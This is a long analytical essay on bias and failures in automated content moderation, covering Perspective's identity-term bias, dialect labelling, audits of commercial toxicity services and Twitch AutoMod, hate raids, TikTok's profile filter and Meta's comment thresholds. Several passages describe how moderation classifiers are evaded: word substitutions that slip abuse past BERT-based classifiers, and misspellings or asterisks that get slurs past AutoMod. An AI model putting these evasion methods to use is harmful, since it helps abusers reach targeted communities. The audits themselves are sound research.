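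The effect can be large in a classifier that only counts words. "Gay" appears in 3 percent of toxic comments and about 0.23 percent of the others, so its presence multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13. The odds are about 0.11 to 1 before the classifier reads a comment and about 1.4 to 1 after it sees "gay", a probability of 58 percent. The other words in "I am a gay man" barely change the odds, so "gay" alone determines how the sentence is classified. A longer comment gives the classifier more evidence to weigh against that word, which is one reason live chat, with its short messages, is especially hard to filter.

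Jigsaw's model was a neural network, which can learn that a word is hostile in one sentence and harmless in another. Dixon and colleagues explain that it learns this only if the training data has enough examples where the difference matters. The data had few harmless uses of "gay", so treating the word itself as a sign of hostility worked well enough.

People who abuse a group supply the misleading examples simply by naming it, so none of this requires a false report or a prejudiced labeler. Other causes can add to the effect. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the makeup of a site's users, labelers' biases and how researchers choose which comments to label. For instance, if researchers search for slurs to find enough abuse, their data will contain an unusually high share of hostile messages about the groups those slurs name.

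### Adding harmless examples

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues tried adding harmless uses of the affected words until toxic comments made up the same share of each word's uses as of the whole dataset, 9.6 percent. For "gay", which had 370 toxic uses, this would take roughly 3,200 new examples, for a total of about 3,850 uses. Harmless comments containing the word were scarce, so the researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles. They checked 1,000 of these and found 99.5 percent harmless. They also matched the new examples to the comments in length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

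They added 4,620 passages in total. To find out whether any extra text would have helped, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. They tested all the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]".

Their measure of bias compares the false positive rate for each term, FPR*ₜ*, with the rate for all the sentences together:

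False positive equality difference = Σ*ₜ* |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

A model that treated every term alike would score zero. The original model scored 74.13, the control 77.72 and the repaired model 52.94. The researchers trained each model ten times, and these totals presumably add up all ten runs, because a single run could not score above 50 with about 50 terms. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. The repaired model was almost as good as the original at ranking ordinary comments by toxicity.

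The experiment supports both the explanation and the remedy, since harmless text helped only when it contained the affected words. But more than two-thirds of the measured bias remained, and the researchers had chosen the terms by hand. Rieder and Skop note that the list covered ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability, among other areas, but left out class. The repair also would not help with an identity term nobody had thought to include, such as a new name a community had adopted for itself.

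### The paired sentences of 2020

The problem was still visible in May 2020, when AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 percent for toxicity, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3 percent.

This pair changes gender as well as the adjective, so we cannot tell how much of the gap came from the word "Black". The comparison between languages is more informative. A sentence in which a gay man offers his story to a debate scored 30 percent in English, 71 percent in German and 5 percent in French. AlgorithmWatch suggests that different training data probably caused this, which is plausible because the sentence's meaning hardly changes in translation.

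A site with a threshold of 80 percent would not have removed a comment that scored 32 percent. But because the writer's comment starts with a higher score, a mild swear word or an angry phrase could push it over the threshold, while the same addition would leave a French man's comment well below it.

The harm also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site that holds all comments for review and starts with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" would then be reviewed and published sooner, which would disadvantage everyone else.

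### Dialect and the people who label it

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlated with toxic labels in widely used hate speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the data and tested them on tweets in the dialect and tweets by self-identified African Americans. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites the same study as finding false positive rates as high as 46 percent on tweets in the dialect.

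With dialect, the labels themselves were part of the problem. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably written in. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets and found that all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English.

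The comparison by author does not establish which tweets were really offensive, so a higher rate of flagged tweets does not necessarily mean a higher rate of errors. The false positive rate of 46 percent may be too low, because if an annotator wrongly labels a friendly tweet offensive and the classifier agrees, the calculation counts the flag as correct.

The remedy is also disputed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's dialect or race can sometimes feed their prejudices rather than suppress them. The effect probably depends on the annotator. In later research by Sap's team, also summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A platform that hired such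 annotators would both flag harmless posts in the dialect and miss anti-Black abuse. Correcting the labels might not be enough, because *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* points out that a classifier can still learn to associate the dialect with abuse when every label is right.

Dias Oliva and colleagues studied how Perspective scored posts by drag performers, who often greet each other with mock insults and reclaimed slurs. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Perspective systematically flags too much speech from LGBTQ communities. Perspective may have predicted correctly that many readers would find such a greeting rude, but the performer was writing for friends who would not be offended.

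### When the rule treats every group alike

A platform's rules can produce a racial gap even when the classifier makes no errors. Facebook's race-blind hate speech rules treated contempt for white people the same as contempt for Black people.

Suppose users write 1,000 blunt posts insulting white people and 1,000 posts insulting Black people, half of them blunt and half in code. The classifier catches 90 percent of the blunt posts and 20 percent of the coded ones, so it removes 900 posts insulting white people and 550 insulting Black people. If Black users complaining about racism wrote many of the posts insulting white people, they can lose more posts than the people who abuse them, although the same rule applies to everyone.

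An audit would count no false positives here, because every removed post broke the rule. Better training data would help only by catching more of the coded abuse. To protect the complaints, the platform would have to change the rule or enforce it less strictly against them. Both are policy choices, and people who believe that a rule should ignore race would object to either.

### The commercial services in 2024

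Jigsaw described the problem with identity terms in 2017, so companies have had years to correct it. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services between March and August 2024 and found that all of them still relied on identity terms. The table gives the services' false positive rates on two collections of human-written messages, half of them hateful. For the last column, two of the researchers read a sample of the false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen and judged why each service made its errors.

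| Service | False positive rate, Civil Comments | False positive rate, HateXplain | Share of sampled false positives that were neutral sentences naming a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 27% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 6% |

Perspective's 3.3 percent makes it look better than it should, because Civil Comments comes from Jigsaw and reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Jigsaw's years of work on identity terms may partly explain Perspective's low figure in the last column. However, 23 percent of its sampled false positives came from overreacting to slurs, the highest share of the five. The human judgments are also uncertain, since the researchers concluded that 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful.

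The strongest evidence that identity words themselves affected scores came from swapping them. Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a marginalized group with one for a dominant group in otherwise identical sentences, then compared the scores across 25,738 pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Any difference in score therefore could not come from one group's messages being ruder. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24, while the broader "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white", so the services did not penalize every minority. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

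The audit also shows that the skew Dixon and colleagues described persists in newer data. Among HateXplain sentences that contained one of the neutral identity terms used in the swaps, annotators had labeled 85 percent as hate speech. A company that trained a classifier on HateXplain without adding harmless examples would probably repeat Jigsaw's mistake.

### Whether attacks work better against some groups

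Hostile users might also find it easier to disguise abuse of one group than of another. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for such differences in classifiers built on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They trained each model once on Jigsaw comments and once on ToxiGen. Their attack, which has full access to the classifier, replaces words with close substitutes until the classification changes. Changing "Your observations" to "your terms" got a comment about "imbeciles" past one classifier.

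The attack succeeded on 33 to 69 percent of test messages, depending on the classifier. The paper also reports near-zero accuracy on attacked messages, but that figure appears to count only the messages on which the attack worked, so it cannot show which groups were easier to attack.

The differences between groups appeared after the researchers repaired each model by switching off two of its attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model considers when it interprets a word. For BERT trained on Jigsaw comments, accuracy on attacked messages recovered by 67 percentage points overall, but by 50 points on those that mentioned Black people and 58 on those that mentioned white people. On ToxiGen, accuracy recovered least on messages about Chinese people, by under 10 points. Several other groups had fewer than 30 attacked messages, so their figures are unreliable.

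The study is therefore evidence that a defence can protect some groups better than others, and a platform should check how well its fixes work for each group. Finding out whether the original weakness also differed would require comparing the attack's success rate on each group's messages. The results also combine missed abuse with wrongly flagged messages. In one example, changing "USA" to "us" made a classifier flag a harmless complaint about immigration policy. Attackers can easily disguise their own insults but cannot reword other people's posts, so this kind of attack is mainly useful for evading moderation.

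### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within communities

Many proposals for fairer classifiers recommend having members of the affected group label the data. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such annotators agree about reclaimed slurs. They chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men that they call the f-word, and the b-word for women. Twenty-one people from the groups concerned labeled the posts, six to nine for each slur. The annotators judged whether each use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

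The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as high.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
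| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is outside the group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, so a value near zero, such as the −0.06, can occur even when people seldom disagree. If two annotators each said "report" 95 percent of the time at random, they would agree on about nine posts in ten and still have an alpha of zero. Members of the group may therefore largely agree that outsiders should not use the n-word. The low figures for authors inside the group are harder to explain this way, and interviews with seven of the annotators suggest real differences of opinion. One trans person said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans.

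For each post, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of the same annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators imagined an author from outside the group and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective scored every post containing the word at 0.40 or higher, in effect treating everyone who used it as an outsider. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal, and for the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the judgments about authors inside the group.

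Some of the largest errors had simple causes. For example, Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the post used the British slang word for cigarettes, which the annotators understood.

Chance and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to whole communities. They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so the annotators knew more about AI than most people, and the researchers gave them no training. They also picked posts that another classifier, Detoxify, had scored as either very toxic or not toxic. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so Perspective might do better or worse on an ordinary sample of posts. The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because Perspective's score does not measure how many people would object. The contrast between imagined authors is more reliable, because it compares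 the same score with two answers from the same people.

### What labels from group members can fix

Labels from group members would correct some errors. People who know a dialect or a second meaning will recognize harmless uses that outsiders mistake for abuse, as the annotators did with the cigarettes. But accurate labels would not fix the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found, because most of the messages naming a group could still be attacks. A platform would also need more harmless messages that name the group.

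Where group members disagree, the usual majority vote makes the label depend on who happens to be on the panel. Suppose 40 percent of a community would want a post removed. A random panel of three would vote to remove it 35 percent of the time. Whatever the panel decided, the classifier would learn a single answer to a question on which the community was split.

A platform could instead preserve the annotators' disagreement. If five of nine annotators want a post removed, it could train the classifier to score that post 0.56, and send posts with middling scores to a reviewer. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues similarly recommend that Perspective's successors give scores that reflect how far people agree. This would be more honest, but somebody would still have to decide whether a post that 56 percent of a group objects to should stay up. Letting each user choose what to filter avoids imposing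 one answer on everyone, but a filter for the n-word would hide friendly uses along with racist ones.

Whether a slur is reclaimed or abusive depends largely on who is speaking, which labels attached to the text don't show. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want future classifiers to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, though they acknowledge the privacy risk. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it would support surveillance. If a platform allowed slurs from anyone whose profile claimed membership of a group, hostile users could falsely claim membership too, as the fake Jewish accounts of 2019 did. The conversation may be safer evidence, because a reply from a friend who has exchanged the same joke for months is harder to fake than a line in a profile, and a platform can use it without recording anyone's race or sexuality.

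## Twitch AutoMod and the problem of short messages

A friend's reply helps a classifier only if it can be matched to the message it answers, which is often impossible on Twitch. Viewers share a single unthreaded chat beside a live video, and many of their messages are one word long. "Go home" could be advice to a player whose character is in danger, a joke about a losing team or abuse of a streamer whose parents were immigrants. AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter, has to decide whether to hold the message before other viewers see it.

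### What a few words leave out

Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 million Twitch messages for *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, and 34.7 percent of them were a single word. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that 70 percent of comments had fewer than four words. The popular channels they studied received about 316 messages a minute, or about five a second.

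Much of the missing meaning is in the surrounding chat. Moon and colleagues took 4,583 cases in which a channel's moderators had acted against a user, and asked three annotators which rule the user had broken. When the annotators saw only the user's last message, they could not identify a rule in 33 percent of cases. With up to two minutes of earlier chat, that fell to 8.5 percent, and adding the video lowered it only to 7.5 percent. These figures probably overstate how ambiguous single messages are, because a user's last message was not always the one the moderators had acted on. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) similarly evaluates chat in 50-line conversations, because a line that looks harmless alone can be part of an attempt to groom a child.

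Viewers also write in emotes, small pictures that often belong to one channel. Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026), in *ToxiTwitch*, studied two popular channels where more than 80 percent of the emotes in use were the channel's own. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 correctly explained 93 of 100 emotes available across Twitch but could describe only 20 percent of one channel's emotes and 23 percent of the other's. Even knowing what an emote depicts may not be enough to tell how viewers are using it. TriHard, for example, shows the face of a Black streamer, and some viewers have used it to mock other Black streamers.

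People disagree about how to judge messages even when they can see some of the conversation. Fuchs and colleagues had three games researchers judge 100 messages, showing them the previous ten seconds of chat for each one. The researchers' average Cohen's kappa was 0.55, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Classifiers built for longer texts miss much of the abuse. Moon and colleagues tested four of them on 1,051 abusive comments and as many ordinary ones. The best found 55 percent of the abuse, Perspective found 39 percent, and OpenAI's moderation service found 11 percent. (The paper's table calls these figures precision, but it seems to have swapped the headings for precision and recall. As printed, some of the results would require more false positives than there were ordinary comments.)

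### What AutoMod blocked

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod. They chose Twitch partly because they could open a private stream where no outsider would see the hateful messages. One bot posted messages in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third received Twitch's notices of which messages AutoMod had held and which words had triggered it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent about 300,000 messages, drawn from more than 107,000 comments. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team had to create 30 accounts.

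Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes them with a blocklist before AutoMod runs.

AutoMod has separate filters for different kinds of abuse, each with five levels from no filtering to maximum. The researchers turned on the four discrimination filters (disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender) at the maximum level. The table gives the results for the four message collections they used.

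| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written statements about minorities | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, tweets without open slurs | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

Overall, 78 percent of the hateful messages got through. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, so it did no better than chance. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked contained swearing. The 9 percent block rate for harmless SBIC posts is probably too high, because the "harmless" posts include some that divided the annotators. The researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive.

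AutoMod reacted strongly to slurs. The researchers took 110 offensive, slur-free SBIC posts that it had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Disguised words often got through. The researchers chose 50 sensitive words and phrases that AutoMod always blocked when spelled normally. When they misspelled these but kept the sound, 58 percent got through, and when they replaced some letters with asterisks, 96 percent did. However, AutoMod recognized every disguise of the n-word except writing it backwards.

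Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words if the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. To test this, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them. One was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these sentences at its middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5 percent at its maximum setting.

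AutoMod blocked only 2 percent of ToxiGen's harmless statements about minorities, so this result does not mean that it blocks nearly every friendly message about them. The researchers chose the 20 phrases by hand, and sentences that share a phrase will tend to pass or fail together. The test does suggest that if AutoMod blocks a phrase, adding friendly words around it seldom gets the message through.

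The researchers also tested whether surrounding messages affect AutoMod's decisions. They sent 100 hateful posts alone and then mixed them with 100 harmless ones, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times. Changing the order made no difference. This is good evidence that AutoMod judged each message separately, but the posts were unrelated and not part of a conversation. A test with real replies between regular viewers could give different results. The test messages were also mostly full sentences in English, so the audit provides little evidence about how AutoMod handles messages of one or two words. The researchers did not test Smart Detection, an optional feature that learns from the decisions of a channel's own moderators.

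### The hate raids of 2021

In the summer of 2021, attackers began flooding Twitch chats with hateful messages from large numbers of automated accounts. Users called these attacks hate raids. For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded the chat of 9,664 channels for two weeks in September 2021 and found 60 raids on 57 channels. At least 32 accounts took part in a typical raid, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds.

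The attackers may have found some of their targets through tags, which streamers add to help viewers find their channels. An LGBTQ tag appeared on 13.5 percent of the raided channels and 2.4 percent of the others. For Black or African American tags, the figures were 9.6 and 0.2 percent. But 59 of the 60 raids included anti-Black messages, and most of the raided streamers were white. Han and colleagues conclude that many of the raids were indiscriminate.

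The streamers they interviewed, all Black or LGBTQ, had a different impression. Six of the seven described the raids as aimed mainly at those communities, and one said that attackers had stayed for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Both accounts could be right, because the researchers left out channels averaging fewer than 100 viewers, to respect their privacy, and many targeted streamers had small audiences.

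Twitch disabled accounts that took part in raids, and in September 2021 it sued two alleged organizers, one in the Netherlands and one in Vienna, according to NDTV. It told reporters it hoped the suit would help identify the people behind the attacks (PinkNews, *Twitch sues two trolls for ‘targeting Black and LGBT+ streamers’*, 2021). Many streamers thought the company had acted far too slowly, and some boycotted the site on 1 September.

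Volunteers responded faster than Twitch. A developer called Sery built a bot that checked accounts against shared lists of known attackers, and more than 55,000 channels adopted it within two months. Others made "panic buttons" that cleared the chat and locked it down in one step. Twitch introduced phone verification towards the end of the wave and its own version of the panic button, Shield Mode, in November 2022.

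Some raiders tried to get their targets banned. A separate study with the same main title, *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), describes groups that provoked streamers into breaking Twitch's rules, collected evidence and reported them. These reports can be accurate, so a platform that screens out only false reports would still act on them.

### After the raid ends

Suppose raiders start posting "go home" in a channel where viewers have long used the phrase as advice to the player. The share of its uses that are abusive rises from 2 percent in ordinary weeks to 50 percent during the raid.

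A moderator who blocks the phrase during the raid removes 40 messages, 20 abusive and 20 innocent. Many streamers would accept that for a few minutes. But if the moderator forgets to lift the block and viewers type the phrase 1,000 times over the next month, it removes another 20 abusive messages and 980 innocent ones. In total, 96 percent of the removed messages are innocent.

Fuchs and colleagues used a language model to label their 20 million messages and found that 2.4 percent were toxic, ranging from 0.7 percent in Minecraft streams to 4 percent in Red Dead Redemption 2 streams. At the overall rate, blocking a phrase that is abusive 2 percent of the time would catch slightly less abuse than blocking the same number of messages at random.

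A classifier trained on the raid would make the same mistake, and its operator might not notice. If the operator tests it on other messages from the raid, half of its flags on "go home" will be correct. After the raid, the classifier will keep flagging "go home" because the words are the same and a two-word message contains no other evidence, but only one flag in 50 will be correct.

Moderators can correct a filter by approving messages it holds. Under AutoMod's 2017 rules, however, a fourth approval permanently allowed a term, so the filter would also have let it through in the next raid.

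Hostile users could cause this problem on purpose by flooding a channel with a phrase its regulars like to use. There is no evidence that the raiders of 2021 tried this. Most of their raids included violent threats or other open racism, and a classifier trained on those messages would be unlikely to flag "go home".

### TikTok's rejected profiles

A badly written rule can also block a short phrase, without an attacker or skewed training data. In July 2021, Ziggi Tyler, a Black comedian, tried to edit his profile in TikTok's Creator Marketplace, which connects creators with sponsors. Smith (2021) reported in *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* that the site rejected "Black success" and "I am a Black man" but accepted "Pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy". It also accepted "I am a neo-nazi", according to The Daily Dot. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops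 user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) described a further test in which "Asian lives matter" and "Latino lives matter" were accepted but "supporting Black equality" was not.

TikTok apologized and said it had mistakenly set its hate speech protections to flag word combinations regardless of order. TikTok's example, which Gizmodo also reported, was "Black" together with "audience", because "audience" contains the letters "die".

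This explanation is plausible but incomplete. None of the rejected phrases contains "audience", so the word would have to have appeared elsewhere in the profile. If it did, the rule must have paired "die" with "Black" but not with "white" or "Asian". Someone may have written the rule to catch threats against Black people and never added the other groups. The explanation also doesn't account for why the site let a user praise white supremacy.

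Matching letters inside longer words is a common mistake. *Ottilie* (2026), which describes a virtual host for live shopping, reports that a filter for a three-letter term also removed messages containing "join". The developers fixed this by matching short terms only as whole words. TikTok could have done the same. It also had time for a person to check, because a sponsor can wait to see a profile, unlike viewers in a live chat.

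### Context, intent, delay and streamers' settings

Earlier chat messages can help a classifier judge a short one, but they may not help with every kind of offence. Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict whether moderators had acted against a message. Its F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.95 when it also saw five messages from the start of the two-minute window. For discrimination, however, the score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The data had only about 100 examples of discrimination, and the offence is usually in the message itself, so earlier messages may mostly have added noise. Context could also mislead a classifier during a raid, when a regular's "wtf" appears among dozens of racist messages.

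Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Ansari and colleagues built a system that combines a language model, which processes text and emotes, with a simpler classifier. It takes 60 milliseconds per message, while a channel with 316 messages a minute leaves about 190 milliseconds for each. But the system's accuracy was at most 80 percent on comments the researchers had selected because another classifier had labeled them toxic.

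Even a full record of the chat may not reveal what a speaker meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out that platforms' rules often depend on intent, which classifiers cannot reliably infer from short texts. ToxicBERT, one of its examples, treats a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes as a real one. Among other remedies, the paper suggests asking people their purpose when they post. That might have worked for TikTok's profiles, but in live chat it would irritate users, and a raider could lie or program the bots to answer.

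Behavior is harder to fake than wording. In the raids that Han and colleagues recorded, dozens of accounts posted almost the same text within seconds, and 99.6 percent of the accounts had names that looked like random strings of letters and numbers. A single "go home" message doesn't provide such evidence. The pattern alone isn't proof, because fans also chant, and streamers sometimes send their viewers to greet another channel. But a filter could become stricter about "go home" only during a suspicious burst and only for the accounts taking part, without affecting regular viewers.

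A short delay would give moderators time to see such a burst. If Twitch held messages from first-time chatters for 20 seconds, most of the recorded raids would have ended before any viewer saw them, although the delay would do little against attackers who stay for hours. Delay also disrupts conversation. In a channel with 316 messages a minute, a joke held for 30 seconds appears 158 messages late, when viewers may have forgotten what it was about. One streamer in the interviews worried that barriers against raiders would also drive away new viewers.

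AutoMod's settings may not help streamers much, though there is good reason to let streamers control the filter, since they know their channel's jokes better than Twitch does. At least one streamer responded to the raids by turning AutoMod up to its highest level. In the audit by Shukla and colleagues, moving from the middle level to the maximum raised the share of implicit hate that AutoMod caught from 6.31 to 6.42 percent, while the share of friendly sentences it blocked rose by nine percentage points. The gain might have been larger for open slurs and threats. Streamers can allow particular phrases by hand, but then abusers can use them too. Managing these settings is also extra work for the people under attack. Settings that expire automatically would at least mean they don't have to remember to undo an emergency block.

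Smart Detection could in principle learn a channel's own vocabulary, but a raid would give it an unrepresentative sample. In the example, Twitch could correct for this by counting each abusive "go home" from the raid as one forty-ninth of a training example, which would bring the abusive share of the phrase's uses back to its usual 2 percent. The classifier would then be slow to react if the phrase had permanently turned hostile.

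## Meta's filters and Palestinian speech

In October 2023, Meta tightened its comment filters across much of the Middle East, and then tightened them further for the Palestinian territories alone. Palestinians had complained for years, with good evidence, that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed their posts. Groups that monitor antisemitism also had good evidence for their complaint that the platforms left abuse up.

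### The review of May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, later called for an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned the study from BSR, a sustainable-business consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

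BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of people in Israel and Palestine who speak each language. With Hebrew, Meta more often left up posts that broke its rules. But it also wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and missed some incitement against Israelis.

Some of the gap came from Meta's rules. Its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals banned praise of anyone on a list that draws on US terrorist designations, which BSR says focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas was on the list, and the policy made no exception for praise of a listed group's work as a government. A Gazan who praised Hamas for repairing a road could therefore break the rule, and a classifier that flagged the post would be applying Meta's policy correctly.

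Other likely causes were failures of enforcement. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. It may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different Arabic dialect, whereas Hebrew reviewers usually understood both the language and the context. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because they were trained on reviewers' decisions and reproduced the errors in them.

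Meta could easily miss such copying. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company automatically reassesses many classifiers for accuracy after each human review, so a mistake that the reviewer and the classifier share would count as correct.

At least one error came from a person rather than a classifier. During the fighting, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Facebook said its algorithms had confused the mosque with a militant group, according to Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*. But BSR traced the error to an outsourced worker, who had added the hashtag to a blocklist while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade.

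BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, meaning that a company deliberately treats some people differently. It did find several cases of unintentional bias, in which policies that looked neutral affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently.

BSR's review could not compare how often speakers of each language broke the rules, because no such data existed. Its main finding also combines how much Meta removed with how often those removals were mistakes. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and Meta removes 10,000 posts in Arabic and 1,000 in Hebrew. If one removal in ten is a mistake in both languages, Arabic speakers still lose ten times as many harmless posts. BSR's reasons for expecting more mistakes in Arabic are plausible, but it published no error rates.

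### Three flags

The Oversight Board cites estimates of 1,200 people killed in the Hamas-led attacks on Israel on 7 October 2023, and more than 30,000 killed in Gaza by March 2024. In the first weeks of the war, Instagram users noticed that comments with the Palestinian flag emoji were moving to the bottom of the comments section, where readers had to click to see them. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes several hidden comments, including the one in its headline. Another, on a video of a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Jordan, consisted of colored hearts and the Moroccan and Palestinian flags.

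Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed that the company hid comments containing the flag in certain "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. He cited the policy on dangerous organizations and the ban on celebrating or mocking anyone's death. He also said Meta had no policy specific to flag emojis. The Intercept cut that statement because of an editing error and later restored it.

Stone's explanation may be right for some comments. Three flag emoji on a video of the 7 October killings could be meant to celebrate them, while the same emoji on a video of a demonstration are ordinary support, so, as with "go home" on Twitch, the meaning can't be judged from the comment alone. But the explanation does not seem to fit the hearts and flags on the video from Jordan, and it does not establish whether a classifier reacted to the emoji itself or misjudged its context.

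The Markup (2024) tested Instagram with nearly 100 accounts and found that it hid comments without notifying the people who wrote them. People who don't know their comment is hidden have no reason to appeal.

Meta has also restricted the upside-down red triangle emoji, according to The Intercept (2024). Hamas puts red triangles over its targets in combat videos, which gives Meta a stronger reason to restrict the emoji than to restrict a national flag. But many people have adopted the triangle as a sign of solidarity or protest, so restricting it affects them too, just as blocking the triple parentheses would have affected Jews and their allies.

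### From 80 percent certainty to 25

The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) suggests one reason Instagram may have hidden so many harmless comments. After 7 October, hateful comments from the region surged, and Meta tightened its automatic filters. A Meta manager said that these comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so the company tightened the filters again, but only there.

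A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Warren, dated 14 December 2023, repeats the Journal's figures: Meta normally hid a comment if its system was 80 percent certain that it broke the rules, but lowered this threshold to 40 percent across much of the Middle East and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories. The Intercept also gives the 80 and 25 percent figures, but it and the letter both rely on the Journal, so they are not independent evidence. Meta announced on 13 October that it was lowering a threshold, as Cristiano (2026) notes in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, but that threshold determined which posts Meta stopped recommending, not which comments it hid.

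The table shows how such a change could affect 100,000 hypothetical comments, 4,000 of them abusive. The last column gives the total number of innocent comments Meta would hide if it acted on all scores in the row's range or higher.

| Classifier's score | Abusive comments | Innocent comments | Innocent comments hidden in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% to 79% | 1,200 | 800 | 900 |
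| 25% to 39% | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Below 25% | 1,000 | 93,000 | 96,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 25 percent raises the number of hidden abusive comments from 900 to 3,000 and the number of hidden innocent comments from 100 to 3,000, so half of the hidden comments are now innocent. Even more innocent comments would be hidden if the classifier tended to score Palestinian Arabic too high, a tendency that would fit BSR's concerns.

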